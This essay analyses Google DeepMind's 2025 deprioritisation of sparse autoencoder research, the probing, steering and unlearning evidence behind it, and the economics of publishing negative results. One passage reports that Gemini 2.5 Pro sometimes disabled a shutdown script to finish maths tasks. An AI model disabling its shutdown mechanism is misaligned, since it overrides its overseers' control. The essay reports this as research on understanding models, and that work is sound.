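Smith and colleagues' finding concerned one task and one family of models, but their judgement was much broader. They thought SAEs were "unlikely to be a magic bullet" and extended this view to related methods such as transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models. They wrote that none of these methods was likely to transform interpretability soon, and that plausibly none ever would.

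The team based its decision on negative results from other groups and the known defects of SAEs, as well as on its own experiment, whose results it called "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Nanda repeated this point in an exchange that Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, copied below the post, and added that team members disagreed about how much weight the experiment should have. Nanda found it awkward to announce an overall change of mind alongside a study that was only one reason for it. Readers who see the experiment first can easily mistake it for the whole case.

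Smith and colleagues were fairly sure of their judgement about the SAEs of early 2025 but much less sure about later ones. They considered it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, so they declined to say with any confidence which flaws future SAEs would still have.

The team decided to cut back on "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, "for the moment" or "at least for the short term". It would keep SAEs as a tool, and it said explicitly that it was not committing to giving them up. It gave no figures for how many people would move or how much computing power the change would free.

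Tom McGrath, the researcher whose comment began the exchange, was still unsure what counted as fundamental research. Designing a new training loss for SAEs clearly counts, and using an existing SAE to debug a dataset clearly doesn't. Training a new collection of SAEs for a new model might or might not count.

Smith and colleagues' most far-reaching remark was about the field as a whole, which they speculated was "over-invested" in SAEs, or "somewhat" so in the fuller version of the passage. They thought the large investment had made most sense while people could hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, and that hope had faded. They did not estimate how much the field was spending or how much it should spend. They added that they did not mean nobody should work on SAEs.

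In its December 2025 strategy document, Google DeepMind wrote that it had deprioritised the research "not because we thought the technique was useless" but because SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. In March, the team had presented over-investment only as a speculation that followed from its loss of confidence, not as the reason for its decision.

Smith and colleagues still wanted to see some SAE research, but with less effort spent on improving reconstruction with the same number of latents. They suggested taking a known defect, working out why it occurs, changing something, and checking that the defect has shrunk. Their example was the Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires the first part of the dictionary to give a reasonable reconstruction on its own. This small change to the loss had substantially reduced absorption. They would also welcome ways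 of training SAEs with much less compute, even with some loss of quality, because a tool for rough exploration doesn't need to be perfect.

The team could imagine returning to SAE research if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems of SAEs. These conditions are loose. For example, it is unclear whether a large reduction in absorption would count if SAE probes still lost to linear probes. The team could have used its own OOD test to set a threshold, by saying it would look again once a sparse probe matched the dense one there. Without such a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions have been met, and the team can decide either way without contradicting itself.

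### Where the effort went

The end of the post contains some of the work that the team was leaving. One write-up dealt with latents that are active on more than about a tenth of all tokens and often mean nothing recognisable. The team's usual training penalty depended only on the average frequency of the latents, so one latent active on half of all tokens cost as much as 50 latents active on one token in a hundred. The team tried adding a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

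$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term begins to dominate. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is $3\lambda$ for the single busy latent and $0.55\lambda$ for the 50 quiet ones together. The change largely eliminated the busy latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But it might have split each uninterpretable latent into several that are active less often, which would hide the problem without solving it. When a reader raised a similar worry in the comments, a team member replied that they would probably have checked the idea further if they had been continuing with SAEs, and had thought it better to release it than not.

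The team named three areas it would explore instead: model diffing, which looks for what has changed inside a model between two versions; the study of models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive; and the interpretation of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. By December the team was also no longer aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and it advised researchers to try the simplest method first.

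In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need SAEs or any other access to the model's internals.

The team nonetheless kept producing SAEs. Later that month it released a new collection for the Gemma 3 models, covering every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that Google DeepMind had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools. Google DeepMind trained the new SAEs with the Matryoshka method, which Smith and colleagues had singled out in March as a hopeful sign.

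## When negative results justify a change of priorities

Smith and colleagues relied on their own probing result and on three other projects, in which researchers tried SAEs on probing, steering and unlearning and mostly found that simpler methods did better.

Failures like these justify a lower priority only if several premises hold. The tasks must have given a good SAE a real chance of winning. The failures must be largely independent, since otherwise four of them are little more evidence than one. A method as strong as people had hoped must have been likely to succeed on at least one task. And the flaws behind the failures must be hard to fix, or it would make more sense to fix them. Even then, the premises only support a belief about SAEs. Whether to work on SAEs less also depends on the resources the work takes and what else the team could do.

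### The parallel results

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, then repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, ordinary probes performed better when data were plentiful and clean. The researchers had hoped SAEs would help in harder conditions: as few as two training examples, classes as lopsided as 19 to 1, up to half the labels flipped at random, or out-of-distribution test data.

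To measure what SAEs add to existing tools, the researchers simulated a practitioner who trains several probes, picks the one with the best validation score, and then tries it on the test data. They ran the simulation with five standard methods, and again with SAE probes among the options. With plentiful data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. (An extra option can lower the test score if it looks better on the validation data than it really is.) With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score still did not improve.

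Validation scores are unreliable when labels are flipped or the test data differs from the training data, so in those two conditions the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe did worse on average in both. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

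Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Their own SAE probes used only the last token of a prompt and beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When they took each latent's highest value across the whole prompt, as the Anthropic researchers had done, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent, but the baseline still used only the last token. Once they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

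*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes to push its output toward a concept. Its 500 concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each. The SAE method adds a latent's direction to the activations. One of its competitors, difference in means, adds the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A language model then gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. *AxBench* also measured how well each method detects the concepts.

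| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs were outperformed at both detection and steering, though not always by the same method. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but was worse at steering than the SAE. In steering, plain prompting beat every method that edits activations, including Wu and colleagues' own new method, which scored 0.543. They attributed the poor SAE results partly to the latents' descriptions, which were written by a language model and tend to name individual words instead of broader ideas. The detection scores support this explanation. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917,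 so a suitable latent often existed, but the descriptions had led to the wrong choice. However, choosing latents this way did not improve steering, and a classifier that merely counts words scored 0.914 on detection.

Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this on two small Gemma models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To make sure a model knew the answers, they kept only the questions it got right under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 for the older model. They then looked for sparse autoencoder latents that were often active on hazardous text but rarely on ordinary text, and set those latents to a negative value whenever they became active.

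Setting a latent to zero had no noticeable effect, but negative values worked. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, forcing one latent to about −20 moved the model from more than 99 per cent confidence in the right answer to more than 99 per cent confidence in a wrong one. When Farrell and colleagues used several latents to remove more topics, the SAE approach did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography than an existing method that fine-tunes the model's weights, for a similar amount of unlearning. It appeared to do less damage to the model's predictions on general web text. The researchers still concluded that either SAEs or their intervention method would have to change a lot for the approach to succeed.

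### Whether the tasks were fair

In the exchange with Nanda, Sam Marks doubted that the probing experiment tested SAEs at all. Marks expected that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise much better than dense ones. On this view, the experiment tested the claim that a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Marks still thought the result was valuable, but that it showed a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help.

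Another commenter reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. An SAE may have learned the model's own notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the one used to label the dataset. A probe trained on the labels would then outperform the SAE even though the SAE described the model correctly. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. Kantamneni and colleagues conceded that even the model's "true" concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

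Nanda replied that the probing work was only part of the evidence. Several attempts to use SAEs for useful tasks had failed, SAEs had shown a growing list of defects, and the few successes seemed niche or were limited to discovering things. Nanda also defended the task, arguing that people want to detect harmful intent, so if probes can find it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. A slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

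Marks accepted much of this but separated evidence about SAEs from evidence about the tasks they were tested on. Poor reconstruction and blurry latents are defects of SAEs in particular. But when an obvious method that involves no interpretability beats an SAE, this mainly shows that the task needs interpretability less than people thought. Marks put linear probes in that category when they serve only as classifiers, because using them that way requires no understanding of the model. The steering results fit this reading well, since prompting beat SAEs and also beat difference in means by a wide margin.

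In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a post that followed the exchange, Marks argued that researchers should still look for tasks on which their methods beat the best alternatives in a "fair fight", where every method works under the same limits on data. An insight that lets someone do what nobody else can is less likely to be an illusion. One of Marks's projects met that standard for a while. The task was to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses when every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. Marks and colleagues removed the parts of the model that seemed to track gender and got a classifier that relied on profession. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training later turned out to work about as well.

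A later post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, proposes that if a behaviour is easy to produce and to recognise from a model's inputs and outputs, ordinary machine learning will probably handle it better than interpretability. Marks gives steering and building accurate classifiers as examples. Interpretability has better prospects where something blocks the ordinary approach, as when a model may be hiding what it knows, or when every X-ray of a pneumonia patient comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. By this rule, the probing and steering tests were unlikely to show an SAE advantage, and arguably so was unlearning, since a few quiz questions reveal whether the knowledge is still there. *Position* makes a related distinction between acting on known concepts, where SAEs had done badly, and discovering unknown ones.

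So the fairness premise holds only in part, and how much that matters depends on what people had hoped for. Marks had long thought that rough, partial interpretability could be useful and had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations. Many others had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of what a model represents that they could check for anything dangerous. By the end of the exchange, Marks agreed that those people probably did need to change their minds substantially.

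### How much four failures show

Bayes' rule makes it possible to see how the premises work together. Suppose that someone thinks SAEs are as likely as not to be transformative, meaning that they would make models much easier to understand across a wide range of tasks. Even a transformative method will lose some contests, so suppose that it fails a given test with probability 0.6, and that a method that isn't transformative fails with probability 0.9. These figures are purely illustrative. Writing $T$ for "transformative" and $F$ for one failure, the odds after the failure are

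$$\frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(\text{not } T \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} = \frac{0.6}{0.9} \times 1 = \frac{2}{3}$$

A single failure lowers the person's probability only from 0.50 to 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3. Smith and colleagues similarly wrote that no individual negative result was a strong update. Four independent failures multiply the odds by 2/3 four times, which gives 16 to 81, or a probability of about 0.16.

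The inference from four failures relies heavily on the premise that a strong method would have succeeded somewhere. On the same figures, a transformative method has an 87 per cent chance of winning at least one of four independent tests, compared with 34 per cent for an ordinary one. A win is much more informative than a loss. It multiplies the odds that the method is transformative by 4 (0.4/0.1), so one clear success after the four failures would bring the probability back up to 0.44.

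The best-documented success with SAEs was stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in a setting with little labelled data. Smith and colleagues discounted it because such a simple concept is probably easy for an SAE to capture. They also acknowledged some "signs of life", including unlearning in image-generating models and possible uses in auditing. Discounting a success is reasonable if an ordinary method would have passed the same test nearly as often as a transformative one, but it is risky because almost any success looks niche to someone who has decided that the method doesn't work. The general shortage of successes is harder to dismiss. Researchers usually prefer to publish positive results, and Kantamneni and colleagues, who looked for earlier work in which SAEs had failed to help on a useful task, knew of only two examples. If successes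 had been common, more would have been published.

Marks's objection changes the first of the two failure probabilities. If even a transformative SAE would usually perform worse than a linear probe, its chance of failing might be 0.85 instead of 0.6. Four failures would then lower the probability only to 0.44, a smaller drop than a single failure caused under the original figures.

For the failures to count as independent in this calculation, learning of one must not change the probability of another once we know whether SAEs are transformative. The four projects don't meet that condition. All of them used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma models, so a weakness in that collection could have contributed to every failure. Some of the people overlapped too. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the statement and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the statement and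 the unlearning study. Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, thanked Nanda for suggestions on how to select latents.

The overlap in authors matters because people who work together tend to choose similar tasks and similar ways of picking latents, and so may miss the same things. Some of the evidence does come from elsewhere. The Llama experiments used SAEs from a different group, and Farrell and colleagues trained their own for the older of their two models. The overlap is no reason to suspect a bias against SAEs, since Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda had helped to build Gemma Scope and had good reason to want it to work. Wu and colleagues had a rival method to promote, so if anything they had an incentive to find that SAEs performed poorly.

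Correlation between the tests weakens the evidence from four failures. Suppose there is an even chance that the four tests succeed or fail together, for instance because the quality of Gemma Scope determines every result, and an even chance that they are independent. The probability of four failures is then $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.6^4 \approx 0.36$ if SAEs are transformative and $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.78$ if they aren't. This puts the probability that SAEs are transformative at about 0.32, roughly double the figure for independent tests. If the tests always succeed or fail together, four failures provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.40.

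### Whether the flaws can be fixed

All of these tests used SAEs from 2024 and early 2025, but the team was deciding whether to do research on better ones. A tool that is a poor choice for use today may still be an excellent choice for research on improving tools. The failures count against further research only if that research is unlikely to fix the flaws.

The most direct evidence on this point comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka SAE. Newer designs were better at reconstruction, but as inputs for probes they improved only slightly, and the trend was too small to distinguish from chance. More than a year of improvement on the field's usual measures had therefore made little difference to probing. This could mean that the flaws are deep, or that researchers had been optimising the wrong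 thing, which was the team's own criticism of the field.

Some flaws looked fixable even at the time. In the detection results from Wu and colleagues, most of the deficit disappeared when labelled examples replaced the automatic descriptions. On steering, *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) later reported closing most of the gap by choosing latents for their effect on the output, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to a standard fine-tuning baseline on the same benchmark. The premise that the flaws would persist was the weakest one in March 2025, and Smith and colleagues treated it as weak by declining to predict which flaws future SAEs would have.

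### From belief to priority

Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it. *Rationally warranted promise* takes this distinction from Larry Laudan and develops it into an account of when a theory is worth working on. Nyrup's doctoral thesis builds on the philosopher C. S. Peirce's idea of the economy of research and models the choice of which hypothesis to pursue as a decision that weighs resources against benefits. A scientist can sensibly pursue an idea that is probably false if it takes few resources to test and would matter a great deal if true. Conversely, Smith and colleagues noted that even several successes might not justify the resources needed to develop and train SAEs.

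A researcher can lose confidence in a method and still be right to prioritize it, depending on the value of the alternatives. Suppose that a researcher's year on SAEs is worth 100 units if they turn out to be transformative and 5 if they don't. If failed tests lower the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.16, the expected value of the year falls from 52.5 units to about 20. If the best alternative project is worth 30, the researcher should now switch to it. If it is worth 10, the researcher should stay with SAEs despite expecting them not to be transformative. If it is worth 60, the researcher should have switched before the tests.

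Computing needs also affect the comparison. If the SAE work requires computing power worth 15 units and the other project doesn't, its net value after the four failures is about 5, and even the alternative worth 10 becomes the better choice. The value of a year of work also depends on how many people are already working on the subject, because the first researcher can usually find something important to do, while the tenth may be left with less important work. A drop in confidence can therefore justify moving some people and leaving others where they are.

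Marks's objection matters here for a second reason. If the tests mainly showed that interpretability is less useful than people had thought, they should also lower the estimated value of other interpretability projects. In the example, suppose the alternative worth 30 is one of these and the failures cut its value to 15. SAEs, at 20, would still be the better choice, and the remaining question would be whether to leave interpretability for something else. Conmy drew a similar conclusion in the same exchange, writing that the experience had made him more pessimistic about interpretability in general and that he now did little mechanistic work. The team as a whole moved to other ways of studying models, such as model diffing. The probing, steering and unlearning results can't justify that choice by themselves, because nobody had tested the new directions in a comparable way.

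They fit better with the team's decision to stop trying to improve SAEs while continuing to use them. Training a new SAE takes substantial resources and is worthwhile mainly if the method has a great future. Checking a dataset with an existing SAE can be worth doing even for someone who thinks the method has no chance of being transformative.

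## The argument that announcements save wasted effort

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could have cut back its SAE research without announcing it. The usual reason for announcing such a decision is that it saves other researchers work. This argument holds only if the team has learned something about the method that outsiders don't know, and other groups would otherwise repeat the work to find out for themselves. Those groups must also read the announcement, believe it and change their plans, and what they do instead must be better than what they gave up.

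### What goes missing from the published record

Researchers know about failures that never reach print. Leaving them out causes publication bias, in which the published findings on a question look more favourable than the full set of findings researchers obtained. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) gathers several measurements of this bias. In one set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, researchers wrote up only about a third of the null results. Another study compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the result. It found positive results in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Researchers may save registered reports for ideas they doubt, so publication bias may not explain the whole gap.

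Machine learning has the same problem. Lee cites a review of 82 articles on using it to solve fluid-flow equations. In 93 per cent of them, the researchers claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims relied on a weak baseline. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021), a survey of people who enter language-processing competitions, 70 per cent said they tended to report positive results over negative ones.

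Alignment researchers may do somewhat better, because a forum post has to meet a lower standard than a journal article. Google DeepMind's team got the idea for its batches of short write-ups from the regular updates Anthropic's interpretability team was already posting. But by March 2025 other groups had already published much of the evidence against SAEs. DeepMind's post added one more test, some practical detail that papers usually omit, and the team's decision.

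It is harder to establish whether other groups would have repeated the work, because repeated failures go unnoticed when nobody reports them. Successes do show that people have the same ideas at the same time. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) gives the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two well-known image classifiers that separate teams developed in parallel. Alignment is a much smaller field than machine learning, but many of its researchers were working on SAEs, often with the same free collection of them.

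Some repetition is useful, though. A second group working independently may strengthen the evidence that an approach fails, or discover that the first group made a mistake. So only part of the effort that an announcement prevents would have been wasted.

### Rivals who hide dead ends

A team may also keep quiet because it benefits when others waste effort. Akcigit and Liu (2016) model this situation in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*. In the working-paper version, Akcigit and Liu (2013) introduce the model by contrasting two mathematicians. Timothy Gowers invited colleagues to work on an unsolved problem together on a blog, and 27 people solved a more general version of it in 37 days, helped by seeing one another's failed attempts. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and published an old paper every six months to hide what he was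 working on.

In the model, two firms start work on the same risky project, such as a new drug. With probability $\mu_0$ the project is good and pays a large prize, and otherwise it is a dead end and pays nothing. A firm learns which when its research produces a result. Results arrive at random, at a rate of $\lambda_1$ per month for the weaker firm and $\lambda_2$ for the stronger. Either firm can instead work on a safe project with a smaller but certain prize $\pi$. Only the first firm to succeed on a project gets its prize. Successes are public, for instance because the firm has to patent them, but dead ends are private. Neither firm can see which project the other is working on.

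A firm that reaches a dead end switches to the safe project, where it would like to be alone. If it tells its rival about the dead end, the rival switches too, and the weaker firm's expected profit from the safe project is

$$w = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + r}\,(\pi - c)$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and $c$ is the average research cost per result. If the weaker firm says nothing, the rival stays on the dead end until it discovers the truth for itself, and the weaker firm's expected profit rises to

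$$v = w\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + r}\right)$$

Akcigit and Liu's numerical example uses figures from the drug industry. The weaker firm produces results at a rate of 2.6 per cent a month and the stronger at 6.5 per cent. The discount rate is 0.4 per cent a month, and the safe prize exceeds the research cost by $24 million. On these figures, the safe project is worth about $6.6 million to the weaker firm if it discloses the dead end and $11.1 million if it doesn't.

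Secrecy also does damage when the risky project is good. Each firm knows that a rival's success would be public, so the longer it hears nothing, the more it suspects that the rival has found a dead end and quietly moved on. After $t$ months without news of any kind, the weaker firm's probability that the project is good has fallen to

$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu_0}{1 + (1-\mu_0)\,\lambda_2 t}$$

In the example, it starts at 17 per cent and falls to about 6 per cent after 36 months, when the weaker firm gives up. The rival may have found nothing, in which case the weaker firm has abandoned a project that could still succeed.

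Akcigit and Liu estimate that the weaker firm spends an average of 9.6 months, and the stronger firm 11.4 months, on research that the other already knows to be futile. The two firms together spend $499 million for each successful risky drug, compared with $382 million if they shared everything. Even when the safe project pays only $1 more than it costs, secrecy destroys about 12 per cent of the value the firms could create together. That $1 is enough to make silence the better choice for a firm, because the firm doesn't count the harm to its rival.

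These figures come from a simple model with drug-industry inputs, not from a count of actual waste. The model assumes that firms gain nothing from disclosure and that they compete for prizes only one of them can win, and both assumptions fit alignment research badly. Karl and colleagues cite another economic model, by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which society and the competing researchers both prefer negative results to be published, as long as the competition isn't too fierce.

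Akcigit and Liu's own remedy suggests that firms might need little incentive to report dead ends. They imagine a mediator who makes each firm pay the other for reporting one. When the safe project is worth $1, payments of 50 cents to the weaker firm and 20 cents to the stronger one are enough to make both report immediately. They don't propose the scheme as practical policy. But if payments that small are enough, a little goodwill or concern for the field could replace them. A research team may even want others to work on its next topic. When Google DeepMind's team moved to model diffing, other groups working on it could supply tools, ideas and citations as well as competition.

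### A calculation in person-months

In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms know for certain when they have reached a dead end. A team that gives up on an interpretability method lacks that certainty, so its announcement may deter people from a method that would have worked.

Suppose that ten other groups drop their plans after reading an announcement. If the method really is a dead end, each of them saves the six person-months it would have spent finding out. If the method is live, each loses results worth twelve person-months. Writing the announcement takes one. With $p$ as the probability that the method is a dead end, the expected saving in person-months is

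$$10\,[\,6p - 12(1-p)\,] - 1 = 180p - 121$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the announcement saves 41 person-months on average. If $p$ is 0.6, it loses 13, even though the method is more likely dead than not. The break-even point is about 0.67, because each group loses twice as much from a false alarm as it saves from a correct warning.

The effort of writing the announcement hardly matters. If it took ten person-months, the saving at 0.9 would still be 32 person-months. A larger audience multiplies gains and losses alike, so it doesn't make an announcement safer. With a hundred groups, the saving at 0.9 is 419 person-months and the loss at 0.6 is 121.

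A team can do more by reducing the effort lost when it is wrong. Suppose it states a clear condition for returning to the method, so that the groups notice a recovery within a few months and each loses three person-months instead of twelve. The break-even probability then falls to about 0.34. This is a practical argument against conditions as loose as those in the 2025 statement.

The probability that a research direction is a dead end is the hardest figure to supply, and Smith and colleagues didn't give one. In the earlier Bayesian example, the probability that SAEs were not transformative was 0.84 after four independent failures and 0.68 if the failures might share a cause. Research that isn't transformative is not necessarily a dead end, and the team itself thought some SAE research was worth doing. If every non-transformative direction were a dead end, the expected saving would be about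 30 person-months with independent failures and barely above zero if the failures might share a cause.

The calculation also assumes that all ten groups react and that they have something reasonable to turn to. People can overreact or underreact to someone else's failure, and a group whose next-best project is nearly worthless gains very little by abandoning a dead end.

### Who has reason to announce

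The ten groups in the example receive all the benefit, and the announcing team gets little in return if the failure earns no credit. *Reproducibility* (2025), an article on AI governance, lists the usual deterrents to publishing negative results: journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, few people cite them, and funders favour positive outcomes.

The amount of credit depends on what failed. Karl and colleagues distinguish a new method that doesn't beat existing ones from an established method that turns out to be worse than people thought. They think the research community regards papers about established methods more highly and publishes them more often. Hundreds of people had heard of SAEs, so an announcement about them was likely to be read, whereas a student whose own new idea has failed can't count on any readers. This difference is partly justified, because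 more people need to be warned about a popular method. But many people also need to be warned about an obvious idea that every newcomer tries first and nobody bothers to write about.

Companies have reasons both to announce that they are deprioritizing a method and to stay quiet. A team like Google DeepMind's is unusually well placed to announce, because salaried researchers can change direction without applying for a new grant, and an honest account of why they did so may help the team recruit. The company has much less reason to be open about a method that affects its products. If a competitor is spending heavily on a training technique that doesn't work, the company gains from the competitor's mistake, as in Akcigit and Liu's model. If a safeguard in a deployed system works badly, publishing the details may also help people get around it.

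A grant-funded group's next grant may depend on whether its last one looks like a success. It is unclear how much researchers worry about this. In the survey of language-processing competitions, people gave very mixed answers when asked whether success mattered for their future funding, and the 29 per cent with strong opinions split evenly. A small group that has built its reputation on one method has more to lose than a large team with several projects. The group may have to tell its funder why it changed plans, but it does not have to tell anyone else. The funder may therefore know about failures that other grantees are about to repeat.

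Announcements will therefore come disproportionately from secure teams with well-known methods. A reader who hears of three abandoned methods at large companies and none at small non-profits shouldn't infer that the non-profits are choosing better methods. Teams that do announce may also want their change of direction to look sensible and want others to join them, which gives them reason to be hard on the old topic and generous to the new one.

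AI has increased the potential benefit of reporting failures. Lee argues that it once made sense to leave failures unpublished, because finding the relevant one took longer than trying the idea again. A language model can search thousands of reports in the time it takes a person to read one, so it could find a failure that a researcher would otherwise never have found, if somebody had written it down. Lee also thinks that models trained on published papers may overestimate how often experiments succeed, and proposes experiments to test this but doesn't report any.

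*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) discusses AI systems that generate and test hypotheses on their own. Such a system may propose an idea that people have already refuted, because it finds the early successes and misses the later failures. Chauhan measures this distortion as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, this is 0.92 minus 0.36, or 0.56. The measure doesn't separate unpublished failures from false successes, which can fill a literature even if people publish all their failures. Chauhan also estimates that automated retrieval, writing and review multiply the distortion by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, or about 2.2 in total. These factors are rounded assumptions that nobody has measured in a working system. The basic worry doesn't depend on them, because a system can't retrieve failures that nobody recorded.

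### Ideas that may be unsafe to publish

Some people in alignment object to publishing at all. They argue that many more researchers are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, and that both groups can use most insights about how AI works. Publishing an insight would then help the larger group more, even if a safety researcher had it first. On this view, researchers should share their ideas privately with people they trust or keep them to themselves.

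This objection is weaker for failures than for successes, but it still applies, because knowing which approaches to avoid also saves time for people racing to build more capable models. Its force depends on who would otherwise have tried the failed approach. The people most likely to waste months on SAE probes for harmful intent were interpretability researchers, so that warning mainly helped safety research. A report of a failed attempt to make training more efficient, however, would be useful to every AI company.

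A team that worries about this can still warn other groups by saying "We tried this for a year and it didn't work well enough," without explaining the technical reasons. It can also leave out its new direction, which may be more sensitive than the work it is dropping. But outsiders can't check a vague announcement, so they have to rely on the team's reputation, and they can't tell whether the reason for the failure applies to their own version of the method.

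Anyone arguing for secrecy in general also has to consider how it harms safety research. If safety researchers are few and short of time, repeating one another's failures is especially harmful to their work. Private channels don't reach a student choosing a first project.

### Publishing the result without the decision

A team can warn others by publishing its findings without announcing what it decided to do about them. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with their probing experiments. They added that they could not rule out that SAEs were useful for other tasks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions about priorities. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, they described their aim as providing "a single rigorous data point". They also reported that their results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post a few months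 before. A result like this is easy to revise when nobody has reorganised a team around it.

Publishing a result without an announcement also leaves out the team's circumstances. Google DeepMind's decision depended partly on what else its researchers could do, so a university group with different skills needs the evidence more than the decision.

A team's decision to deprioritize a method carries information that its published results don't. People who have used a method for a year know about small failures, awkward workarounds and abandoned experiments that papers leave out, and their decision draws on all of this. The decision is also more credible than an opinion, because the team is giving up something it has invested in. Readers of the probing paper could wonder whether the researchers still believed in SAEs, but in the 2025 statement the team made its position clear.

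The two forms work best together, as the person-months example shows. At a probability of 0.6, the announcement had an expected loss of 13 person-months because all ten groups dropped the method whether or not it was live. Suppose the team also publishes enough detail that, if the method is live, six of the ten groups can see that the problem doesn't affect their version and carry on. With the probability still at 0.6, the expected saving is $0.6 \times 60 - 0.4 \times 48 - 1$, or about 16 person-months.

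### Other ways to record a failure

Machine learning already has venues for negative results. Karl and colleagues list a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better at NeurIPS, a large annual conference, and another workshop on negative results in language processing. But an online journal for interesting negative results had seen little activity in recent years, and a 2011 special issue on unexpected results had no successor. Karl and colleagues want more such venues, including in subfields, and suggest that reviewers first judge a paper's idea and experimental design without seeing the results. They also want reviewers to ask whether a failure is surprising. That test is reasonable if the goal is to save effort, because other people will try an idea that looks promising.

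But a new venue can only help people who write up their results. If researchers abandon two-thirds of null results before writing them up, most of the loss happens before any editor is involved. Pre-registration addresses this by having researchers file their plan before running the experiment, so outsiders can see that the experiment exists even if no paper follows.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, considers this idea for alignment. Researchers would register their experiments, and a linked journal would guarantee publication whatever the result. This might prevent everyone from trying the same bad idea first. But the post argues that readers learn almost nothing from a failed project unless they trust that its researchers were competent. Somebody would therefore have to check the quality of the work, and good reviewers' time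 may be better spent elsewhere. A registry could also create security problems. If it left out dangerous topics, the gaps might show newcomers where to look, although the author suspects that this argument proves too much, since it would count against any clear map of the field.

The author concludes that the database "doesn't seem like a very good idea" given what it would take and its chance of success. The author suggests small grants for writing up negative results, and public support for the practice from well-known researchers. Google DeepMind's statement came close to the second suggestion, since a prominent team was sharing its own negative results. Grants would do more for groups that lack the time to write theirs up.

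The newest option is the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its scope statement says, "Negative results are in scope and we would like more of them." Its examples are impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the researchers can explain why they failed.

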